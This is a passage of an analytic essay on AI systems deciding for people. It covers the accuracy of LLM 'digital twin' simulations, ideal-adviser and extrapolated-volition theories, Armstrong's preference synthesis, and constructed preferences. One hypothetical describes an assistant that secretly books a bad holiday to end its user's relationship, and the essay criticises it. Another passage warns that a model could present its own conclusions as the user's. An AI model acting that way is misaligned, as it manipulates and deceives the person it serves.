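Here the richer data did not help. The average error was 0.29 for simulations given both interview and survey answers, 0.27 for those given only demographics, and 0.28 for a guess that everyone would make the average choice. In the $5 game, an error of 0.29 would be about $1.45. The correlation between simulated and real choices was lower with the richer data, at 0.45 against 0.56. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but the model did this by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

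When the participants played again two weeks later, their choices had a correlation of 0.90 with their earlier ones and an error of 0.21, so erratic choices alone do not explain why they were hard to predict. The files may have held too little relevant information. No participant said in the interview how they would play such a game, and a language model that searched the transcripts found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves and which values they express, but not how those values affect what they do when money or reputation is involved.

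The researchers gave the simulations what this report calls stated preferences, and the simulations were good at predicting further stated preferences. A woman who describes herself as generous will probably tick the generous answer on a survey, and a simulation can learn that from her description. The description may not show how much of her $5 she would give to a stranger in one of the study's games. These games were small and played once or twice online, so they are a weak guide to large decisions. But only in the games did participants have to give something up to be generous, and a machine that acts for someone will mostly make choices that involve giving something up.

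### A copy that is steadier than the original

People often give a different answer when asked the same question again. On survey questions with ordered answers, such as degrees of agreement, participants' answers had a correlation of 0.76 with their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between simulated and real answers on these questions, which rises to 0.74 after a standard correction for inconsistency in both. The correction divides 0.64 by the square root of the product of the participants' and the simulations' correlations with themselves. This implies that the simulations were much more consistent than the participants, with a self-correlation of roughly 0.95 or more.

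The comparison is uneven, because a participant lives through two weeks between her answers while the model receives an identical file each time. Consistent answers from the simulation are therefore no evidence that it is right. If her relatives asked ten times whether she would accept the treatment and got "yes" every time, they would know no more than after the first answer, since a program that answered "yes" to every question would be just as consistent.

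A simulation that always gives a person's usual answer will predict her choices more accurately than one that wavers as she does. But if she would say "yes" only seven times in ten, a constant "yes" hides that she was torn. Her surrogate would want to know that, because it might be a reason to choose something reversible or to give more weight to her welfare. A developer could have the model give a probability instead, though someone would then have to check that predictions of 70% came true about seven times in ten.

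For the same reason, a predictor could score higher than the 79.5% benchmark. If every survey question had two answers and everyone wavered to the same degree, people who agreed with themselves 79.5% of the time would give their usual answer about 88% of the time. A predictor that knew each person's usual answers would then score about 88%. The real survey is more complicated, but the fine-tuned model's 75.2% may be further from the best possible score than a comparison with 79.5% suggests.

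Some evidence also suggests that simulations copy how a person answered on a particular day. The survey answers in the file came from the same wave of the study as the answers the simulations had to predict. When the simulations were scored against the answers participants gave two weeks later, the richest ones fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while demographic simulations stayed at about 60%. A machine that will act in the future should be judged by the lower figure, and two weeks is much shorter than the 15 years between the woman's note and her treatment.

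### Unfamiliar questions and weaker results

The other large study is much less encouraging. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) reports 19 preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The 1,784 participants came from an existing panel, described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues), whose members had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other topics. To create each person's digital twin, the researchers put all of that person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They then asked each person and their twin the same new questions.

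They measured accuracy by the distance between the person's answer and the twin's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is one step out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 83.3%. On this measure the twins averaged 74.8%, while random answers averaged 62.9%. GPT-4.1 reached 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with 14 demographic facts. Adding the person's hundreds of other answers raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier text of the same study, reports 81.7% for panel members' agreement with their own answers, although on different tasks.

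Earlier reports made simulations look better partly because they presented accuracy as a ratio. The 2024 version of Park's study gave 85% for the General Social Survey, and the first tests on the Columbia panel gave 88%. The researchers got the second figure by dividing the twins' accuracy of 72% by people's own consistency of about 82%. This corrects for questions that people answer inconsistently, but it also raises the score of predictors that use no information about the individual. In Park's data, always giving the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time, but dividing by people's consistency of 79.5% would raise the score to 75%. The 2026 version reports raw accuracy alongside people's own consistency.

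The twins did better at telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher ratings had twins that did too. The correlation averaged 0.20 with the full file, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. So the additional data carried some information about individuals, even though it barely changed the average error.

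The correlation between predicted and real answers can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate how strongly they feel a lack of control, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. The model might predict 3 for both from demographics alone, but 3 for the first and 5 for the second from the full files. Every prediction is still off by one, so accuracy is the same, but the model now puts the two people in the right order. Something similar happened with the real answers to that question in the study, where the full files raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

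The right measure depends on how the predictions are used. A charity deciding whom to telephone first only needs to rank people correctly, but a system deciding for one person usually needs to predict that person's actual rating. If it acts whenever the predicted rating is 3 or more, it will act for the first person, who gave a 2 and would not have wanted it to.

### Two kinds of correlation

Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 for personality traits, which can't be compared directly with the Columbia study's 0.20 because the two figures measure different things. Park's team correlated each person's simulated and real answers across questions, while the Columbia team correlated the simulated and real answers to each question across people.

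Suppose Ann and Ben rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7: hospitals should be clean, work is satisfying, and queuing is fun. Ann gives 7, 4 and 1, and Ben gives 6, 5 and 2. A program predicts 7, 4 and 2 for both of them. Across the three statements, its predictions have a correlation above 0.9 with each person's ratings, because nearly everyone likes clean hospitals better than queues. Across people, its predictions have no correlation with the ratings, because they are the same for Ann and Ben and so don't capture how the two differ.

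Park's figures show the same effect. The demographic simulations had a correlation of 0.73 on personality, but their average error was no smaller than if they had given every participant the average score. Most of that 0.73 probably reflects what people have in common. The rise from 0.73 to 0.86 is more informative. Error fell as well, which suggests that the interview and surveys helped the model describe individuals.

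### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins differed from the people they were meant to copy. The twins were too alike, with answers that varied less than the humans' for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information than to the real person's. They were closer still to those it gave from demographics alone, which the researchers treat as stereotyping. So a twin of the woman at 75 might mostly give the answers the model gives for 75-year-old women in general, with small adjustments for the rest of her file.

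The twins' accuracy also varied between groups, and was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Their errors sometimes leaned in one direction. Compared with the humans, they expressed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. If someone distrusts automated decisions, her twin could therefore be too accepting of them when it decides on her behalf.

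The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality, a tendency to know more and reason better than the person would. The twins usually got factual questions right when their human counterparts did not. They also did not show some well-known human weaknesses, such as favoring whichever option lies in the middle of a range. The researchers suggest that twins might be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies. But the extra rationality presumably comes from the language model, so there is no particular reason to expect it to match how this woman would correct her own mistakes.

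People tend to keep whatever option is preselected for them. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new, unpublished one, probably because the famous experiment was in GPT-4.1's training data. This is worrying for decisions in new circumstances, because success on a well-known test may depend on the test having been in the training data.

Park and colleagues ran versions of several of these checks on their own simulations and got better results. Demographic simulations again resembled a generic simulation more than the person. But simulations given interviews and surveys matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64%, and were also slightly closer to the person than to the demographic prediction. Their accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's own consistency did, and they had almost no partisan lean. Only the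 hyper-rationality in the games did not improve.

A newer model explains part of the difference between the studies. When Park's team replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, the richest simulations' scores on the survey rose from 68.3% to 72.8%. Demographic simulations' scores rose by about as much, from 56.2% to 60.4%, so the advantage of a rich file stayed at about 12 points. The Columbia team tried GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and no version achieved a correlation above 0.23.

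The match between the file and the questions probably matters more. Park's simulations predicted survey attitudes from other survey attitudes and from an interview that covered politics, religion and work. The Columbia twins had to use personality scales and reasoning tests to predict answers to questions about job adverts and surcharges. To find out how much could be predicted from the file, Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on it, together with other people's answers to the same new questions. Even when the model was trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This gives simulations some support, because the twins did as well as a statistical model trained on about 180 people. But it also suggests that a better language model would not have made the predictions accurate if the file lacked the relevant facts about the person.

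### People are less consistent than their simulations

Even in Park's richest simulations, attitudes matched political ideology more closely than they did among the real participants. The average strength of the correlation between a survey attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in simulations built from demographics, and 0.38 in those built from interviews and surveys. Many people hold opinions that rarely go together; a devout conservative may favour assisted dying, for example. A simulation is liable to replace that opinion with a more typical one, though it might be the opinion that matters in a decision about treatment.

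Simulated people also tend to overreact to the details of a question. In one of Park's five experiments, participants read about a nursing-home employee who switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident, and the researchers measured how much the employee's intent changed participants' desire to assign blame. Across the five experiments, the richest simulations typically exaggerated the effect of such a change almost fivefold. In *Overstating attitudes, ignoring networks*, Choi and colleagues (2026) similarly find that simulations of people responding to misinformation overstated the connection between believing a claim and sharing it, and largely ignored those people's personal networks.

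These results suggest that a simulation may get the woman's decision wrong by giving one sentence in her file far more influence than she would have. The sentence, about comfort and a longer life, is memorable, and the question about the treatment draws attention to it. Her actual decision might depend on whether her daughter was in the room, whether she liked the doctor, or how her neighbour had fared with something similar, and little of that is in the file.

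### From a survey answer to a decision

A survey can show that a simulation has learned a person's attitudes and can extend them to related questions. That could be enough for much of what an assistant does. A simulation that is 72.8% accurate would still get more than one answer in four wrong, but errors like ordering the wrong lunch do little harm, and the person can correct them. They can send the lunch back, and the complaint is added to the record of their preferences.

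However, an average over survey questions treats every error alike. Misjudging her confidence in banks counts as much as misjudging her view on something she has cared about all her life. A simulation could score well by getting the ordinary questions right and still fail on the few that matter most to her. Or she might waver on questions she has never thought about but be predictable on the important ones, in which case the average would understate how well a simulation could serve her. To find out, researchers would have to ask each person which questions matter most to them and score those separately.

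People also answer survey questions quickly. Park's participants answered more than 220 questions in a median of 55 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. If the woman could decide about the treatment herself, she would probably take days. She would ask what "some loss of memory" meant, talk to her family and perhaps change her mind. A simulation that correctly predicted her 15-second answer might still be wrong about the decision she would reach after those days.

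Researchers could get better evidence by recording a simulation's predictions before people make real decisions, such as patients choosing between two treatments or employees accepting or refusing a job, and then comparing the predictions with what people chose. Such tests would be slow and would need consent, and their results might not transfer from one kind of decision to another. Work on predicting patients' treatment preferences, discussed in a later section, faces the same difficulty. Until someone runs these tests, relatives who learn that a simulation of the woman "accepts" the treatment have a reasonable guess at how she would have answered a questionnaire, but they would still have to judge for themselves whether she would have consented to the treatment.

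## The view that the machine should follow what the person would want on reflection

A simulation that predicted the woman's decision perfectly would repeat her mistakes. If she would refuse the treatment because she had confused it with a drug that harmed her neighbour, the simulation would refuse it too. On the reflective view, the machine should instead make the choice she would make if the confusion were cleared up.

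People already expect each other to act on what they would want on reflection. The essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. A friend who passed him the glass would be following his choice but not giving him what he wanted. People also disown choices they make with full knowledge, as the smoker does, and they would change some ten-minute decisions after a weekend's thought. In all these cases, the person would probably prefer an agent that corrected the choice to one that copied it.

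On this view, a machine has a reason to depart from what someone chose if he would have chosen differently on reflection, but it may not do whatever it judges best for him. If a devout patient would refuse a blood transfusion after learning all the facts and thinking about them for a year, the machine should refuse it for him, however much good the transfusion would do.

### From ideal advisers to extrapolated volition

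Philosophers worked on this idea long before such a machine could be built. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the suggestion that a person's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. One difficulty is that an informed person has different needs from an uninformed one. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of him already knows and has no wish to look. Later philosophers therefore developed ideal-adviser theories, which ask what the informed version would want for the actual person or advise him to do.

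Peter Railton (1986) said that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. David Lewis (1989) held that to value something is to want to want it, and that values are what people would value if they could imagine the alternatives as fully as possible. On his account, a smoker who wants cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value them. Michael Smith (1994) said that people have reason to do what fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. He also expected fully rational people to have the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances. If he was right, enough reflection would remove much of what makes one person's wishes differ from another's, which is a difficulty if the machine is meant to decide as one particular person would have wished.

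In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar standard for a powerful AI, which would follow the combined and extrapolated wishes of all humanity. He introduced the idea with an example about one man. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision and having box B his "volition", because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

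Yudkowsky's machine would work out what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The last condition goes beyond correcting factual errors. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts other people. An AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

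The further a machine extrapolates from a person's present wishes, the less clear it is that the result is still what that person wants. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. The example shows why present wishes may not be enough, but a Greek warrior might be appalled by the person he would become after centuries of reflection.

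Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. He would accept some other conclusions only after a lot of education and argument, and he could not understand the most distant ones. Two other measures, spread and muddle, concern how definite the result is. Spread is high when the extrapolation could come out in several ways. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain if he got a banana and also complain if he didn't.

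These measures help with a case in *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on people whose own motives conflict. A user asks an assistant for a good holiday destination for her and her partner. The assistant predicts that after years of reflection she would realise she stays with him only because she fears living alone, and would want to leave. It books somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up. Even if the prediction is correct, the booking depends on a wish the user would not recognise today. Yudkowsky says that a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree. He applies a different rule to very powerful machines, but an assistant booking holidays is much more like a person helping a friend.

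In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky outlines how a machine could carry out the extrapolation. It would build a model that predicts the person's decisions and separate her ultimate values from her beliefs. It would then replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. In the bleach example, the first run predicts that the man will drink from the glass, and the second predicts that he will ask for water. Separating values from everything else that goes into a decision is the difficult step, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it cannot be done from behaviour alone.

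### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong responded to his own proof with a plan for making the separation, which he explains in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He argues that people can lie about their preferences and fail to act on them, but usually know when they are lying, because what they say differs from how they picture the options to themselves. He therefore looks for preferences in those mental pictures. Counting the pictures as the person's preferences is an assumption of the kind his proof showed somebody has to make.

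The machine starts by finding partial preferences. A partial preference compares outcomes within a small mental model that leaves out almost everything else in the world. For example, someone going to the cinema pictures seeing the film alone or with a friend, and prefers to go with the friend, without considering the economy. Since nobody can yet read these models directly, a program would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as answers to short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long one can lead a person towards an answer or create a preference she did not have before.

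Next the machine groups similar preferences and gives each a weight on a common scale. A questionnaire might score the woman's fear of hospitals out of 100, while the hours she will travel to see her grandchildren measure her love for them. These two numbers can't be compared directly, but her answer to a question that involves both, such as whether she would spend a night in hospital to gain a month with them, gives a way to convert one into the other.

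Her higher-order preferences, which are about her other preferences, then raise or lower those weights, and the machine adds everything up into a utility function. Armstrong expects the sum to be a compromise between most of her preferences, because preferences are rarely exact opposites. He treats preferences about what sort of person to be, such as wanting to believe only the truth, as more fragile, and combines them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one.

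Suppose the woman dreads hospitals, which favours refusing the treatment, and wants to see her grandchildren grow up, which favours accepting it. A program measures the strength of each preference with three different questions. Her answers about the dread give 5, 6 and 7, an average of 6, and her answers about the grandchildren give 4 every time. She also wishes that fear influenced her less, so the program subtracts the strength of this higher-order preference from the weight of the dread.

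| What the program takes into account | Weight for refusing | Weight for accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two partial preferences | 6 | 4 | Refuse |
| Also her wish to be less fearful, at strength 3 | 3 | 4 | Accept |
| The same wish at strength 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | Refuse |
| The wish at 1.5, with a penalty for inconsistent answers | 3.5 | 4 | Accept |

The method does not let a higher-order preference win automatically. A wish to be less fearful reverses the decision only if it is strong, which seems right. If a clinic could treat her at home, that option might satisfy each partial preference three-quarters as well as the option that satisfies it best. It would then score 0.75 × (6 + 4) = 7.5 on the original weights, higher than either refusing or accepting.

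The last row is more worrying because a seemingly technical rule determines whether the woman gets the treatment. *Full toy model for preference learning*, which works through the method for an invented robot, includes an optional rule that reduces each weight by the standard deviation of the answers behind it. The standard deviation of 5, 6 and 7 is 1, so the dread loses another point, while the consistent answers about the grandchildren lose nothing.

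The robot in the toy model sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins, and it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. To finish the calculation, the method treats the average egg on the belt as equal in value to the average egg elsewhere. This gives some positions on the belt positive values that make no sense. One of the robot's higher-order preferences, that only the bins should matter, happens to remove them. The woman's preferences have a similar gap if she has never compared memory with time. A default rule would have to fill it, and she might have no higher-order preference to correct the result.

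Armstrong wants a single utility function mainly because it is stable. He argues that agents without one tend to lose things they value without gaining anything, and to drift towards having one anyway, perhaps in a direction nobody would choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale, and that preferences leave out much of what values mean. For instance, when the woman says that a death would be undignified, she is describing what would be wrong with it as well as giving it a low rating. If the program records only "−5 for dying in hospital", it loses her reason, which may be needed to decide a new case.

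### Staying near ordinary life

Armstrong thinks contradictions in a person's preferences are easier to deal with than situations the person has no preference about yet. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he describes a country that elects a dubious leader who starts to act like an authoritarian. Citizens may have firm views about resisting tyranny and about accepting election results, but this case has features of both. They haven't considered a case like it, so they have no partial preference about it and could honestly decide either way.

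He gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations and would rather avoid situations where a person's categories no longer apply, because he thinks a very bad result is more likely there than a very good one. He doesn't object to large changes as such. A world with spaceships and familiar morals concerns him less than one in which nobody can tell whether a copied mind is still the same person.

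In *Full toy model for preference learning*, strange objects start to arrive on the belt. Some change shape, some are alive and some glow. The robot can press a button to stop them. A robot that cares only about eggs and cubes can ignore the objects. One that also loses points when an egg or cube leaves the room unsorted does not know whether the objects count as eggs or cubes, so if it is cautious it may give up some points to press the button.

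This is sensible advice for a machine that can influence which situations a person gets into. A system that arranges the woman's finances, for example, can leave out investments that she would not have understood. But she can't avoid the choice she faces at 75, since refusing the new treatment also settles how her life goes. The treatment is also not very exotic. She understands illness, memory and family well, but has no view on how to trade one for another.

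### "Do what I would have wanted you to do"

A language model seems to offer a shortcut. The user could give it her file and the instruction "Do what I would have wanted you to do", perhaps adding "after careful thought". Nobody would need to weigh partial preferences or write a utility function, and the machine would have no score to maximize. As its language ability improved, it would also interpret what she meant more accurately. For example, it would not take "get me that glass" to apply if the glass contained bleach.

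The main objection is that a model trained only to predict existing text continues a document the way such documents usually continue, rather than obeying an instruction. The prompt might end with the heading "What I decided after a year of thinking about my treatment". On the internet, a page with that heading is probably a magazine column or a short story that ends with a lesson learned. A better predictor would write a more convincing column, but nothing in the training requires it to work out what this woman would have decided after a year of thinking.

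Companies now train their assistants further to follow instructions, so the objection no longer applies in its original form. But that training rewards answers that people or automatic graders approve of, and there are hardly any examples of what a particular person would have concluded after a year of reflection that she never carried out. A model that generates a few thousand words of reflection before answering may reach its own conclusions and present them as hers. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they copied, which suggests that this is a real risk.

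The instruction probably works best for small corrections to what a person wants. Many people have written about what they would have done had they known a fact, or about a fear they were glad to have overcome, so a model has plenty to draw on for the bleach or the needles. Researchers could test such corrections by recording a model's prediction, giving the person the missing facts and a week to think, and then comparing the prediction with what she decides. They would have nothing to check the model against for conclusions that would take her years to reach.

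### Lives that nobody can compare

The philosopher David Sobel argued against ideal-adviser theories in 1994, and *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out four of his objections. The simplest is that a person's outlook changes, so she has many ideal advisers. The adviser idealised from her at 60 may disagree with the one idealised from her at 75, and choosing between them seems arbitrary.

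The next two concern experience. Sobel argues that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave her unable to experience another without bias. A woman who has spent 40 years as a nun can't then find out what it is like to be a carefree traveller who has never taken a vow. The best an adviser could do is live one life, lose all memory of it, live the next, and recover every memory at the end. But suddenly remembering a life of faith as an outsider is very different from living it, and Sobel thinks the adviser might be driven insane by the process. (Whether anyone can choose rationally between lives that would change what she values is a question for a later section.)

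In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) says such theories rely on a "birds-eye point of view" from which a person could take in the points of view of all her possible selves. Like Sobel, she doubts that one person could occupy it. She also asks why the adviser should have any authority. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) reports that for Rosati a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. An adviser transformed by so much experience might no longer share enough of the person's concerns for its advice to count as hers.

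Sobel's remaining objection applies especially to the woman. An adviser who had known far better lives might decide that she would be better off dead, much as healthy people may think about a life with brain damage. The adviser would be judging her life by how far it falls short of the adviser's own. With its perfect memory, the adviser might find two years of forgetfulness unbearable to contemplate, although she might enjoy most of them.

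Yudkowsky answers some of this in his comments on the essay. People typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, and he suggests that this explains the adviser's harsh verdict. Since such judgements are inconsistent, a proper idealisation would already have replaced them with judgements about the outcomes themselves. He also denies that the adviser must adopt the desires of every life it considers. He knows that if he became addicted to heroin he would want it desperately, but he doesn't regard that as a reason to give him heroin. He thinks the adviser should judge possible lives by the person's present values, while knowing accurately how each life would feel to her.

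His answer doesn't require taking up every point of view at once, and it suits a machine that has to decide as this woman would have wished. But it favours the person she is now. For someone who has never cared about music, it would give no weight to the love of music she might develop, even if she would be very glad of it afterwards.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* prefers a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine simulates many versions of the person, with different starting points and experiences, and lets them vote and bargain. No version has to live every life, so Sobel's amnesia problem disappears, and the vote settles disagreements between the woman's earlier and later selves. But no member can compare its life with all the others, and the objection about being better off dead remains. Somebody also has to choose the members. If most of the possible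 lives would drive her mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad.

The essay also points out that philosophers were trying to define what is good for a person, so a single absurd case could refute the definition. A machine needs only a good enough estimate. Sobel's and Rosati's objections therefore matter little for a system that corrects a mistake about a glass, but much more for one presented as able to tell whether the woman would have been happier in a convent.

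### When the order of reflection changes the answer

Suppose the woman is undecided about the treatment and hears two accounts of memory loss. A friend describes five contented years with a failing memory, which by itself would move her 2 points towards accepting. Her sister reads out letters from the years when their mother had dementia, which by themselves would move her 2 points towards refusing. Like many people, she gives less weight to anything that goes against her current leaning, in her case half.

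If she hears the friend first, she moves to +2, the letters bring her back to +1, and she accepts. If she hears the letters first, she moves to −2, the friend brings her back to −1, and she refuses. The facts, the woman and her way of reasoning are the same in both cases. More reflection makes the difference larger, because hearing both accounts again takes her to +2 if she heard the friend first and to −2 if she heard the letters first.

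A designer could treat the half weight as a bias and remove it. The order would then make no difference, but the two accounts would cancel out and leave her with no preference. The designer could also have the program try both orders and average the results, which again gives zero. Either method removes the dependence on order without showing what she would have decided.

Higher-order preferences can have the same effect. Suppose she wants to be more open-minded and also wants to stand by her convictions. If she works on being open-minded first, she may come to see her convictions as stubbornness, while if she starts with her convictions, she may come to see open-mindedness as weakness. *The self-unalignment problem* suggests that people have many resting points, possibly infinitely many, at which their preferences and higher-order preferences agree. Armstrong prevents endless cycles of adjustment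 by arranging the preferences in levels and letting each adjust only those below it. This ensures that the process finishes, but the result can depend on which preference is placed on which level.

The order is less likely to change the decision when the considerations on one side are much stronger. If the friend's account would move the woman by 6 points and the letters by 2, she would accept either way, at +5 if she heard the friend first and +1 if she heard the letters first. Most everyday corrections are probably like this, and no order of reflection would make the man want the bleach. Relatives would most like a machine's help in closely balanced cases, where the order is more likely to change the decision.

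### Who chooses the procedure

Every version of this view has to specify how to idealise a person, and people's values affect which specification they find reasonable. The economist John Harsanyi wanted preferences formed in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice", which presumably means a calm one. Suppose a grieving widow can't bear to sell her late husband's workshop, but would sell it if she were calm. One person will regard her grief as a disturbance to filter out, and another as part of what the workshop means to her. More information about the widow would not settle which of them is right.

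Armstrong and the defenders of reflective equilibrium differ in a similar way. Someone reaches reflective equilibrium by revising her preferences until they agree with each other and with her views about them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong objects that this favors simple preferences. A person who cared about nothing would be in perfect equilibrium, and people who started out very different could end up alike because the process had discarded most of what they cared about. He would rather keep those preferences, even if they remain messy. But a philosopher who prized consistency might gladly give some of them up, and his method could then be less faithful to her wishes than reflective equilibrium.

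One reply is that the machine should act only on conclusions that many reasonable procedures share. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* makes a similar point about humanity. However people's wishes are extrapolated, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings. For one person, a program could vary the order of the arguments, the length of the reflection and the rules for weighing preferences. If the woman accepts a flu injection in every version, the machine can arrange it. If she accepts the new treatment in only some versions, it should leave the decision to someone else. Yudkowsky similarly proposes that his AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. He also wants distant, uncertain extrapolations to lose weight as reasons for an action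 much sooner than as reasons against one.

This would prevent many bad decisions if the procedures are independent. If one language model simulates all of them, they may agree because they share its errors. The reply also gives little guidance for when the procedures disagree. Yudkowsky's preference for warnings does not help much with the woman, because her doctors would have to refuse the treatment to heed a warning against two years of confusion, and accept it to heed a warning against an early death. They could perhaps start the treatment and stop if she seemed distressed, but only if the memory loss comes on slowly.

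Another reply is to let the person choose the procedure. Yudkowsky's definition includes this by having the machine extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". Rosati argues that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu gives a related reply in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that the ideals are themselves among her motives. In Armstrong's method, her ideals can change both how much each of her preferences counts and how the machine combines them.

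At 60 the woman could have written, "Correct me if I have the facts wrong, ignore my fear of hospitals, leave my faith alone, and stop if my daughter could no longer follow the reasoning." This would have given a machine far more guidance than "comfort before a longer life". She could also have tested these instructions while she was well, by reading the system's conclusions about smaller decisions and changing the instructions when she disagreed.

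But she might choose a procedure badly, just as she might a treatment. A better informed version of her might want different instructions, and finding out what that version wants would take another procedure. The simplest way to stop the regress is to accept the instructions she actually gave. She then keeps the final say, though some of her mistakes will remain. If she left no instructions, as is usual, the system uses the designer's defaults. And if different reasonable defaults lead to different decisions about the treatment, she may never have had a preference about it that reflection could reveal.

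## The view that some preferences do not exist until the person decides

The woman may have no preference about the treatment until she decides, because she would form one by deciding. In that case, a researcher who interviewed her for a month, or scanned every cell in her brain, would find only things she might form the preference from, such as her dread of hospitals, her love for her grandchildren and her memories of nursing her mother.

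If this view is right, better measurement will not help. More data or a better model might correct a system that infers the wrong goal or simulates a person badly. But if the woman has no preference, a system that accepts the treatment for her is neither right nor wrong about what she wants. It makes a decision she never made, and its developer presents that decision as hers.

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic quotes a comparison with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and people might likewise read their preferences with some error, as they read body temperature. The second calls pitches as they are, and people might simply know their preferences, as they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", and preferences might likewise not exist until the person decides. Slovic thinks the evidence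 mostly favours this third view.

### Bets that people rank in two ways

Much of that evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a safer bet, with a high chance of a modest win, and a riskier one, with a lower chance of a large win. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1, an average gain of $3.95. The riskier one offered a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2, an average gain of $3.94.

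About an hour later the students saw the bets one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers one bet to another should ask more for it. But 127 students (73%) asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

The students were not indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the ratings were as high for choices they later reversed as for the rest. Careless answers do not explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each student had one true preference and sometimes misreported it. If p is the probability of truly preferring the safer bet, fitting the results would require p × (1 − p) to equal 0.295,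 which is impossible because the product is at most 0.25, when p is one half.

In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. They made every choice and set every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. Six of them still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five sometimes did.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. When choosing, they have no such starting point and can compare the odds of the two bets directly. One student said that pricing and choosing "gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

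A person who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other can be exploited, as a transcript of an interview by Lichtenstein and Slovic shows. A student had three times chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, but his final prices were 400 points for the bet he chose and 550 for the one he rejected. An experimenter could therefore sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer, with no bet to play, and the experimenter could start again. Of the 11 students interviewed after the roulette experiment, six changed some answers after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this trick. The other two refused, and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

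Economists had good reason to doubt the result, since their theories assume that people already have a ranking, which their choices reveal. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit its application to economics. According to Slovic, they designed their experiments around 13 possible objections. The reversals persisted even when they offered stronger incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case people behaved differently around psychologists.

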